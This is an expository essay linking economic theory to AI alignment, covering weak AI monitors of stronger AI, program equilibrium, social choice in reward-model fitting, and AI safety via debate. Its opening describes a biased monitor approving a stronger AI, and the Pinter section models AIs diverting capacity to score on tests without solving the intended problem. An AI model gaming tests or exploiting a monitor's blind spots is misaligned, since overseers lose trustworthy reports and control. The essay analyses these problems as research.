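In another of their examples, a human relies on a weaker AI to monitor a stronger one. The monitor can see the stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but has a bias of its own. Suppose the stronger AI's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. A monitor that can only approve or reject will approve, because the two biases are in the same direction. The human's average squared error is then 0.09, slightly worse than the 0.083 from ignoring the AI. If the monitor can set the stronger AI's rewards instead, the error falls to 0.01, the square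 of the monitor's bias.

Bergemann and colleagues can remove even that error by restricting the monitor to a particular menu of rewards. If the monitor misreports the stronger AI's bias, the reward it has chosen will sometimes lead the stronger AI to take an extreme action that is very bad by the monitor's own preferences. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. The result shows that a principal can be much less capable than the agent and still lose nothing. But it requires the stronger AI to respond to its rewards exactly as the model prescribes, an assumption that alignment researchers doubt.

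### Losses that fall on other people

Even a well-informed principal may accept a risk that falls mainly on others. Carlier and Davidson raised this in a footnote, suggesting that competition could make dangerous delegation worthwhile for each principal while leaving humanity worse off. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a whole economy with this problem.

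Each firm's AI divides its computing capacity *A* between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. If it diverts an amount *b*, its objective is

$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b),$$

where Π is the firm's profit, *f* is the score, and *m* is the share of profit that the firm expects to keep. The owner knows this objective but cannot enforce how the AI uses its capacity. The more capacity AIs divert across the economy, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all output, *m* is 0.9.

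Market prices restrain the AIs to some extent. When the AIs divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. But the growing risk of disaster lowers *m*, which reduces the reward for useful work without affecting the score. If this second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Profits and consumption are lower at the high level, where the AIs keep diverting because the expected disaster has made useful work less rewarding.

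Hanson's modest losses are thus one possible outcome in such an economy, but a worse one is possible even if the AIs are no smarter. Firms may also install too much AI, since each ignores the risk it adds for the others. To estimate the losses, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion, while their more pessimistic answers implied much greater losses. These answers are guesses by the kind of system the economic model describes, so they are a poor basis for a forecast.

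## Commitment, and agents that can read each other's programs

In the agency models, a court enforces whatever contract the owner and the manager sign. Without a court, each side has to judge whether the other will still want to keep its promise when the time comes. Economists have long studied how people can gain by making it impossible to change their minds. Alignment researchers came to the same subject through software, because anyone who can read a program can check what it will do before acting.

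### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Suppose a factory costs a firm 10 to build and will then earn 30. The government promises to take only 15 in tax, which would leave the firm a profit of 5, so the firm is willing to build. Once the factory is built, the firm cannot recover its 10 and will run the factory as long as it keeps any of the earnings. The government then does best by breaking its promise and taking 29. A firm that foresees this won't build, so both sides get nothing.

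The government's aims stay the same. Its promise was useful because it influenced the firm's decision, and after that decision the promise has no further use. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard reference is a 1977 article on government policy by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Robert Strotz had written in 1955 about people who abandon their own plans even when nobody else is involved, such as a dieter who sincerely plans to refuse dessert next week and then eats it.

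A law that fixed the tax at 15 and that no later government could repeal would make the government 15 better off, even though it only removes an option. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues trace the general observation that giving up options can help to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. Their examples of commitment devices include money-back guarantees, prices published in a newspaper, and an airline website whose short menu keeps customers from raising other options.

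### Deciding as if one had committed in advance

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, needs no commitment device. An ordinary agent picks the best action still available given what it has learned, while an updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned anything. If firms can tell what kind of decision-maker they face, an updateless government takes only the promised 15, because a policy of breaking the promise would have earned it nothing.

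A more controversial case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100. On heads, it pays the agent 1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450 on average. The updateless agent pays even after the coin has landed tails, when paying just costs it 100.

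Philosophers had made related proposals earlier. David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating them. Edward McClennen's "resolute" chooser carries out a plan because it was a good plan to adopt, even if a different action now looks better. Both philosophers, like Dai, evaluate a whole plan or disposition rather than each step separately.

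They were answering different questions, though. Kydland and Prescott asked how to make policy when the public anticipates it. Gauthier asked whether self-interest gives people a reason to keep agreements, and hence to be moral. McClennen asked whether a rational person can stick to a plan without being forced to. Dai wanted a decision rule for an AI that others might copy or predict.

The assumptions differ too. Economists usually assume that a decision-maker will give in to temptation unless something prevents it, whereas Gauthier and McClennen argue that a rational person can resist. Updateless decision theory goes further than resolute choice, since the agent in the coin puzzle acts on the plan it would have made, even if it never made one. So although the ideas are similar, the later ones are not rediscoveries of time inconsistency.

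### Cooperating only with a copy

The history of commitment by software is more exact, and most of it concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are symmetric.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns Ann 1 more whatever Bob does. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

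Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Ann submits a program that cooperates if Bob's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Bob submits the same program, both earn 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects, so he earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

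*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and credits it to the economist Preston McAfee (1984) and to J. V. Howard. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) attributes the idea of having programs play games to Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments matched programs against each other about 200 times in a row. CliqueBot doesn't need earlier moves to respond to, as Axelrod's programs did, because it reads the opponent's text.

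The subject got its name from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He proved the result for the prisoner's dilemma and then a much more general one. Each player in a game has a security level, the highest average payoff they can get if everyone else tries to keep it low. He showed that any outcome the players can reach by randomising independently is an equilibrium between programs, as long as everyone gets at least their security level.

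To prove this, he had all the players submit the same text, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish any player who submits something different. Each program compares the texts, then carries out its part of the plan if they all match or its part of the punishment if they don't. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems, and had long known similar ones for games that players repeat many times, where the punishment comes in later rounds.

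The theorem allows unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. If Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time, Ann averages 1.5 and Bob 3.5. Ann's average is above her security level of 1, so a pair of programs can make this outcome an equilibrium. Readable programs thus make cooperation possible but don't determine which agreement the players choose.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to a program makes it a different type of player. The spaces don't change how the program works, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each instead of 3. A programmer can add a list of acceptable variants, but this helps only with variants the programmer thought of.

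Looser text checks are easy to fool. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A defector could have gained their cooperation by pasting in that string.

### Devices and contracts in economics

Economists soon took up Tennenholtz's model. Kalai and colleagues replaced programs with abstract devices and a table of what each device does against each opposing device. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

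The devices avoid contradictions by responding to each other rather than to each other's actions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. A table cannot contain such a contradiction because it gives a definite action for every pair of devices. It also doesn't need self-reference. A flexible lawyer has to recognise other flexible lawyers, but no text has to describe itself.

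Their theorem also covers outcomes that Tennenholtz's does not. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. When the players randomise independently, the best equal outcome is for each to fight with probability ⅝, which gives them 3⅛ each on average. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin for the 10, but they would normally need someone they both trust to toss it.

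Kalai and colleagues need no trusted third party. Each player chooses a random number between 0 and 1 as part of a device. The devices add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and give the 10 to Ann if the result is below ½ and to Bob otherwise. Ann cannot bias the result, because Bob's number makes every result equally likely whatever she picks. If she submits a device designed for a different deal, Bob's device fights and she gets at most 2.

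Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, use self-reference. They study contracts that depend on other people's contracts, such as a state law that exempts residents of any state with a reciprocal law. The law needs to define "reciprocal", and the natural definition refers to itself, since a law is reciprocal if it exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws.

The mathematical solution starts by giving every possible text a code number, known as its Gödel number. Next, Ann writes a template with a blank *x*:

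> Cooperate if the other contract is the text you get by taking template number *x* and writing *x* in its blank. Otherwise defect.

Ann then fills the blank with the template's own number. Her contract now requires the other contract to be the text produced by filling that template with its own number, which is the text of her contract. Programmers use the same trick to write a program that prints its own code, called a quine.

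Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for the case where everyone's circumstances are common knowledge. They mainly study players with private information. In that case, they find that contracts of this kind achieve less than a central mechanism designer could, because the contract a player offers may reveal what that player knows, and others can respond to it.

Peters and Szentes also saw the problem of the extra spaces. In a January 2009 version of their paper, they point out that a machine that recognises its own description will defect against an equivalent machine with a different description. They suggest a contract that cooperates with any contract expressing the same function, however it is worded. This contract is well defined, but a judge might be unable to apply it because no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary texts express the same function.

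### Cooperation by proof

Alignment researchers found a different fix. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

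The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each program's action depends on what it can prove about the other's, so it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to find no proof and defect. Running the opponent's program does not help, because that program would run the first one in turn, and neither would ever finish.

The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*S* for "there is a proof of *S*", and take a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove □*S* → *S*, then it can prove *S* itself. This is surprising because "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true" sounds like a harmless statement of trust in the system. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

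1. Using the same kind of trick as Ann's contract, construct a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true".
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can verify this, so it can also prove "*L* has a proof". Together with *L* itself, that gives a proof of *S*.
3. We assumed that if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true. So if *L* has a proof, *S* is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is *L* itself, and the system has now proved it. So *L* does have a proof.
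5. By step 3, *S* is true, and the system has proved that as well.

Now let *A* be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that Bob's does. Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, and Bob's cooperates if there is a proof of *A*. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each statement, so it would make both programs cooperate:

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$$

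The proof system can establish this just by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *A* and *B* outright, so both programs find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate. No similar argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for a proof of cooperation.

The argument doesn't depend on the wording of the programs. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, as long as those systems have enough in common. This solves the problem of the extra spaces. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, because if Bob submits something else, Ann's FairBot either defects, leaving him with at most 1, or correctly proves that his program cooperates, in which case he gets 3.

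Barasz and colleagues were dissatisfied that FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could earn 4 by defecting. They argue that ordinary life is full of such "players", and that nobody with a cold feels obliged to help the virus spread in return for its not having mutated into something worse. So they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and also that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

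The further check needs a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel showed that ordinary arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom for this check, which lets it cooperate with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

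PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent, because another program can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of its code. Barasz and colleagues also report that any program of this type that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to cooperate with some sufficiently slow and cautious variants of FairBot. In games with several good agreements, neither proof search nor Tennenholtz's theorem determines which one the players should choose.

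### Shorter proofs and simple copying

A real program has to stop searching at some point. The argument above shows that a proof exists, but if FairBot checks only proofs up to a fixed length, that proof might be too long for either program to find. Andrew Critch closed this gap in an article in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* (2019) by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If the limit is high enough, two bounded FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

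Even this version is far from practical if the program checks every possible proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts that are 100 characters long, and the proofs are much longer than that. Critch's result is valuable because it shows that cooperation by proof doesn't depend on infinite computing power.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other in a chain of nested runs, until one cooperates unconditionally. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.05, the chain ends after 20 runs on average.

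It is easy to check that this is an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose Ann submits the copying program and Bob submits one that cooperates with probability *q* each time it runs. Ann's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, so Bob's average payoff is

$$1 + 3\,[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q] - q \;=\; 1.15 + 1.85\,q \quad\text{when } \varepsilon = 0.05.$$

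This is highest at *q* = 1, where Bob gets 3. The outright cooperation that makes the program stop also means that it cooperates with an unconditional defector one time in 20, which slightly lowers its payoff. Each entry below is the average payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
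|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Copying program, ε = 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

The copying program also cooperates with FairBot, as Oesterheld proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Two programmers can therefore cooperate without first agreeing on which of the two methods to use.

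### Who had read whom

The forum's work on the subject began with a passing remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky about AIs that know each other's source code. *Freaky Fairness*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Slepnev, traces a series of posts to that remark. In a later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, Slepnev proved that CliqueBot makes cooperation an equilibrium. The game, the conclusion and the proof match Tennenholtz's first theorem, and the draft mentions no economics. Tennenholtz used a simplified language without loops, whose programs can randomise, while Slepnev allowed any program that reads the other's code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". This difference does not affect the proof, which needs only a program that can compare its own text with its opponent's.

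In a 2012 post, *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, Slepnev reported that he had accidentally come across the work of Tennenholtz, Peters and Szentes, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. He had searched the literature before, but with the wrong keywords. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire had also searched at his request and found nothing. The episode gave Slepnev "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

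This is much better evidence than a missing citation, because two people looked for the earlier work and missed it, and one of them said so in public. Slepnev re-proved Tennenholtz's theorem.

Forum contributors also came close to Tennenholtz's folk theorem. *Freaky Fairness* claimed that programs could reach an efficient outcome in any game where any number of players can transfer payoffs. In January 2011 a reader found a mistake, though Slepnev still believed the result for two players. A commenter on the later draft suggested that the folk theorem for repeated games should also hold for a game played once with visible code. Tennenholtz had published a proof of this in 2004.

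The forum had some contact with economics. One contributor to the *Freaky Fairness* discussion quoted at length from a game theory textbook by the economist Ken Binmore. Binmore had written in 1987 about players modelled as computing machines that exchange their code numbers before a game, although Barasz and colleagues note that he rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Another commenter recognised some of their own earlier ideas as "trying to reinvent parts of cooperative game theory".

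Slepnev introduced cooperation by proof in 2010, according to the LessWrong post that announced the Barasz paper and shares its title, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. *AI cooperation in practice* presents an early version as a puzzle about programs that search for proofs that they will return the same value. When Slepnev found the academic literature two years later, he wrote that, as far as he knew, academics had not discovered the proof-based part.

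The economists' closest equivalent is Peters and Szentes's contract that ignores wording. It addressed the same weakness a year before Slepnev's post, but it requires the other contract to express one particular function. FairBot cooperates with any program it can prove will cooperate, including programs that behave quite differently from FairBot against other opponents. The two repairs are similar but rest on different assumptions, and neither theorem implies the other.

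By 2014 the researchers had read the earlier work. Barasz and colleagues cite McAfee, Howard, Tennenholtz, Kalai and colleagues, and Peters and Szentes, and they credit Slepnev with the proof about FairBot. LaVictoire, whose search had failed, is a co-author. The paper is a credited extension of program equilibrium, and its main result is a new theorem. Critch's article is also a credited extension, since it compares its result with the text-matching equilibria of Tennenholtz and Fortnow.

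How much Tennenholtz drew on earlier work is harder to judge. Barasz and colleagues say that he "reproduced" the result of McAfee and Howard, but his reference list includes neither. His discussion does mention conditional moves "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson", and a footnote cites an online encyclopedia of philosophy. He more likely meant J. V. Howard, but Nigel Howard had also written about conditional strategies, in 1971. Peter Danielson is a philosopher who had programmed agents of Gauthier's type.

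Tennenholtz knew that someone had already discussed the idea, and he presented his contribution as making it rigorous. His first theorem was already known, but the evidence doesn't establish that he rediscovered it independently. His general folk theorem for programs was new.

The economists clearly borrowed from computer science. Kalai and colleagues first called their paper "Meta-Games and Program Equilibrium", and they devote a section to how their model differs from Tennenholtz's. Peters and Szentes discuss both earlier papers, but insist that their own model is a traditional contracting model, not a contribution to computer science. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, also credit Tennenholtz with making precise the idea of contracts that depend on each other. Kalai and colleagues and Peters and Szentes both acknowledged borrowing from Tennenholtz, and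 in both cases the borrowing led to new theorems.

Oesterheld also credits Tennenholtz, and presents his program as a remedy for the fragility of CliqueBot. A forum commenter had described nearly the same program years earlier, though without an equilibrium theorem. In a discussion of a LessWrong tournament, *Prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, the commenter proposed a "MimicBot" that almost always simulates its opponent and copies its move, but occasionally cooperates outright so that the simulations don't go on forever. The commenter asked whether there was any literature on such a program. Oesterheld mentions a LessWrong tournament in the 2026 interview, which shows only that he knew of it by then.

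Later work draws on both literatures. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, builds on the economist Françoise Forges's extension of commitment games to players with private information. It adds devices that reveal a player's information only if the other player's device meets certain conditions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof in an appendix and uses language models to interpret other players' code, which Barasz and colleagues had needed formal proofs to do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has language models write the programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) takes its definition of equilibrium from Tennenholtz and the name of its field from Critch and colleagues.

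## Combining human preferences and judging rival arguments

So far, each agent has had one principal with one set of aims. A company that trains a chatbot asks many people to compare its answers, and these annotators often disagree, so training has to combine their preferences. Social choice theory, which economists and others have developed since the 1950s, studies voting rules and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. When an answer is too complicated for anyone to judge unaided, some alignment researchers want two AI systems to argue about it in front of a human, as lawyers do in front of a jury. Economists have also studied competing advocates.

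### One reward for people who disagree

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The model gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that an annotator prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

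An answer whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73 per cent of the time. This is the softmax choice rule for two options. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the rule for any number of options, and McFadden's model of one-off choices uses it too. Alignment researchers often use the name "Bradley–Terry–Luce", which credits Luce but not McFadden.

The model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of rewards. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70 per cent, compared with 60 for A and 20 for C. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

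| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the vote between A and B wrong because no set of rewards can reproduce all three results. Fitting chooses the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. Setting the derivative with respect to *r*(*a*) to zero gives, for every answer *a*,

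$$\sum_{c \ne a} P_{\text{model}}(a \succ c) = \sum_{c \ne a} P_{\text{data}}(a \succ c).$$

So the model has to match each answer's total wins, but not each separate result. A's two predicted win rates add up to 120 per cent, as do its two actual ones. Suppose each answer is also compared with itself, which adds half a win to both its predicted and actual totals. Every answer is then compared with the same set of answers, and its predicted wins rise with its reward. The answer with more wins must therefore have the higher reward.

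Ranking options by average wins is the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. Among 100 annotators, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40.

Small changes in procedure can reverse the result. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted reward puts A first. A also comes first if the company replaces each set of votes with the majority's verdict before fitting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems do this. A company could make either choice for convenience without realising that it changes the winner.

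### What comparisons leave out

B isn't obviously the wrong answer, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours compromises like this, and that critics say it rewards blandness.

Whether the compromise is better depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example much like the one above. The first option is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest, so its average is 6. The second is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, for an average of 2.8, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. A majority prefers the first option to each of the others, and it has the highest average, but the fitted reward ranks the second option highest.

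The compromise could just as easily have the higher average value, for instance if the 60 per cent who prefer A to B hardly care which they get. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everyone. A rival option might be worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, which makes it better on average, or 1 to half and −3 to the other half, which makes it worse. Annotators split evenly in both cases. The fitted ranking does match the average values if disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

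The same problem arises when a company combines data that people labelled for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and nothing in the data marked which was which. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The standard model gave the harmful response a higher reward in 25 per cent of the pairs. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so in 4 per cent, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

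Their own method predicts a range of rewards for each answer, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of this range cut the failures to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

Voting theorists also warn that people may vote dishonestly. In the first example, if more than 20 of the 60 annotators who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's score falls below 120 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Dummett for this weakness of the Borda count. Paid annotators may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but a company that collects feedback from the public should probably expect some people to do so.

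### A theorem with many discoverers

Halpern and colleagues trace the Borda result back through a series of rediscoveries. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, while working out how to rank tournament players, found that predicted and actual wins must match. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered this in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed the model correctly described the contests. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem about rankings in nearly its present form.

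Anderson's "Relationships Between Borda Voting and Zermelo Ranking" appeared in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite two other articles from that journal, but neither this one nor Zermelo. They say that Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored similar results in 2014, and they credit voting theory with the rule itself. Their theorem about rankings is the same as Anderson's, but the application to human feedback and the method of predicting a range were new. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites both Anderson and Siththaranjan for the result.

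### What alignment research took from voting theory

Several groups connected social choice to alignment at about the same time. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They describe the relevant communities as "mostly disjoint" and want alignment researchers to avoid "reinventing the wheel". Computer scientists had held regular workshops on social choice since 2006. Many of these researchers considered themselves part of the AI community, but few had worked on aligning modern systems.

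Conitzer and colleagues bring over the idea of independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of one option shouldn't make any other option win or lose. The method in the example with three answers fails this test. With only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, everyone ranks it just below B, and adding it makes B the winner. This matters for chatbots because a language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

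Some fault of this general kind is unavoidable. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair without regard to the other options. Different rules have different faults. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three well-known rules produce three different rankings from the same 23 ballots. They want developers to choose a rule openly. For instance, a jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a voting rule could combine those rankings before developers fit a reward model. Their paper credits the field it borrows from, and it proposes a research programme instead of proving theorems.

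In an ordinary election each candidate can receive any score, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it works from their features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of features, a subject they call linear social choice. Their new theorem shows that fitting such a reward in the usual way can violate even a unanimous preference.

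| Answer | Length in words | Accuracy score | Rank for 60% of annotators | Rank for 40% of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 400 | 5 | 1st | 4th |
| X | 200 | 4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Y | 100 | 5 | 4th | 2nd |
| Z | 100 | 5.1 | 3rd | 1st |

The larger group likes long answers and the smaller group likes short ones. Y and Z are equally long, and everyone prefers Z because it is more accurate. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward adds about 0.17 for each extra hundred words and subtracts about 0.07 for each extra point of accuracy, so it ranks Y above Z.

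This happens because annotators report only the order of the answers. X does better than its length alone would predict, and its only other distinguishing feature is low accuracy, so the fit gives accuracy a negative weight. The gap between Y and Z is tiny, but the same weights would rank an answer with an accuracy of 2 above an equally long one with an accuracy of 9.

Ge and colleagues prove that such failures are possible for a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. Every standard voting rule respects unanimity in ordinary elections, and Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that Bradley–Terry does too when each answer can have its own score. The failures arise because scores must instead be computed from features. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects unanimity and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum of features can match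 the majority's view on every pair. They borrow their axioms, with credit, but the linear setting and the impossibility result are new.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

According to Halpern and colleagues, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy later extended the theorem by showing that unanimity can also fail with reward models more complex than weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

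Ariel Procaccia and colleagues addressed clones by giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Their guarantee requires annotators to split almost evenly between near-copies, so it doesn't cover the example in which everyone sees that C is worse than B. If B and C together get the same weight as A, B still narrowly wins.

Instead of using a single reward, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of choosing answers, possibly at random, that no alternative would beat on average in a majority vote. With the three answers above, it always chooses A. If a third of annotators rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, every answer loses to another by two to one, so the method picks each a third of the time.

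Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. Halpern and colleagues note that others have independently rediscovered it, including machine-learning researchers who called it the von Neumann winner. They also report a theorem by Paul Gölz and colleagues about how much average value a method can lose in the worst case when annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators reliably tell good answers from bad ones and each makes only one comparison, Nash learning loses about as little as any method can. The standard method can lose at least twice as much.

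Asking for more information may help more than changing the rule. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same 50–50 split as one that is divided over them. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. Some of this research has also returned to economics, where *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes Ge's theorem.

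### Letting two AI systems argue

All of this assumes that annotators can tell which answer they prefer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems, each trying only to win, give their answers and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

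In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of every consideration about both places, but each side has chosen its best reply at every step. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

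Irving and colleagues support debate with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. They replace the human judge with one that can do only a modest amount of computing, enough to check a completed sudoku but perhaps not to solve one. With two ideal debaters, this judge can settle any question that a computer could answer using a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time.

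Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 80,000, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, she would have passed this check whichever halves Bob chose.

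Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59 per cent of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 74 per cent when the liar did not have to name a digit at the start, because it could then switch the digit it was arguing for during the game.

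### Advocates who can hide evidence but not forge it

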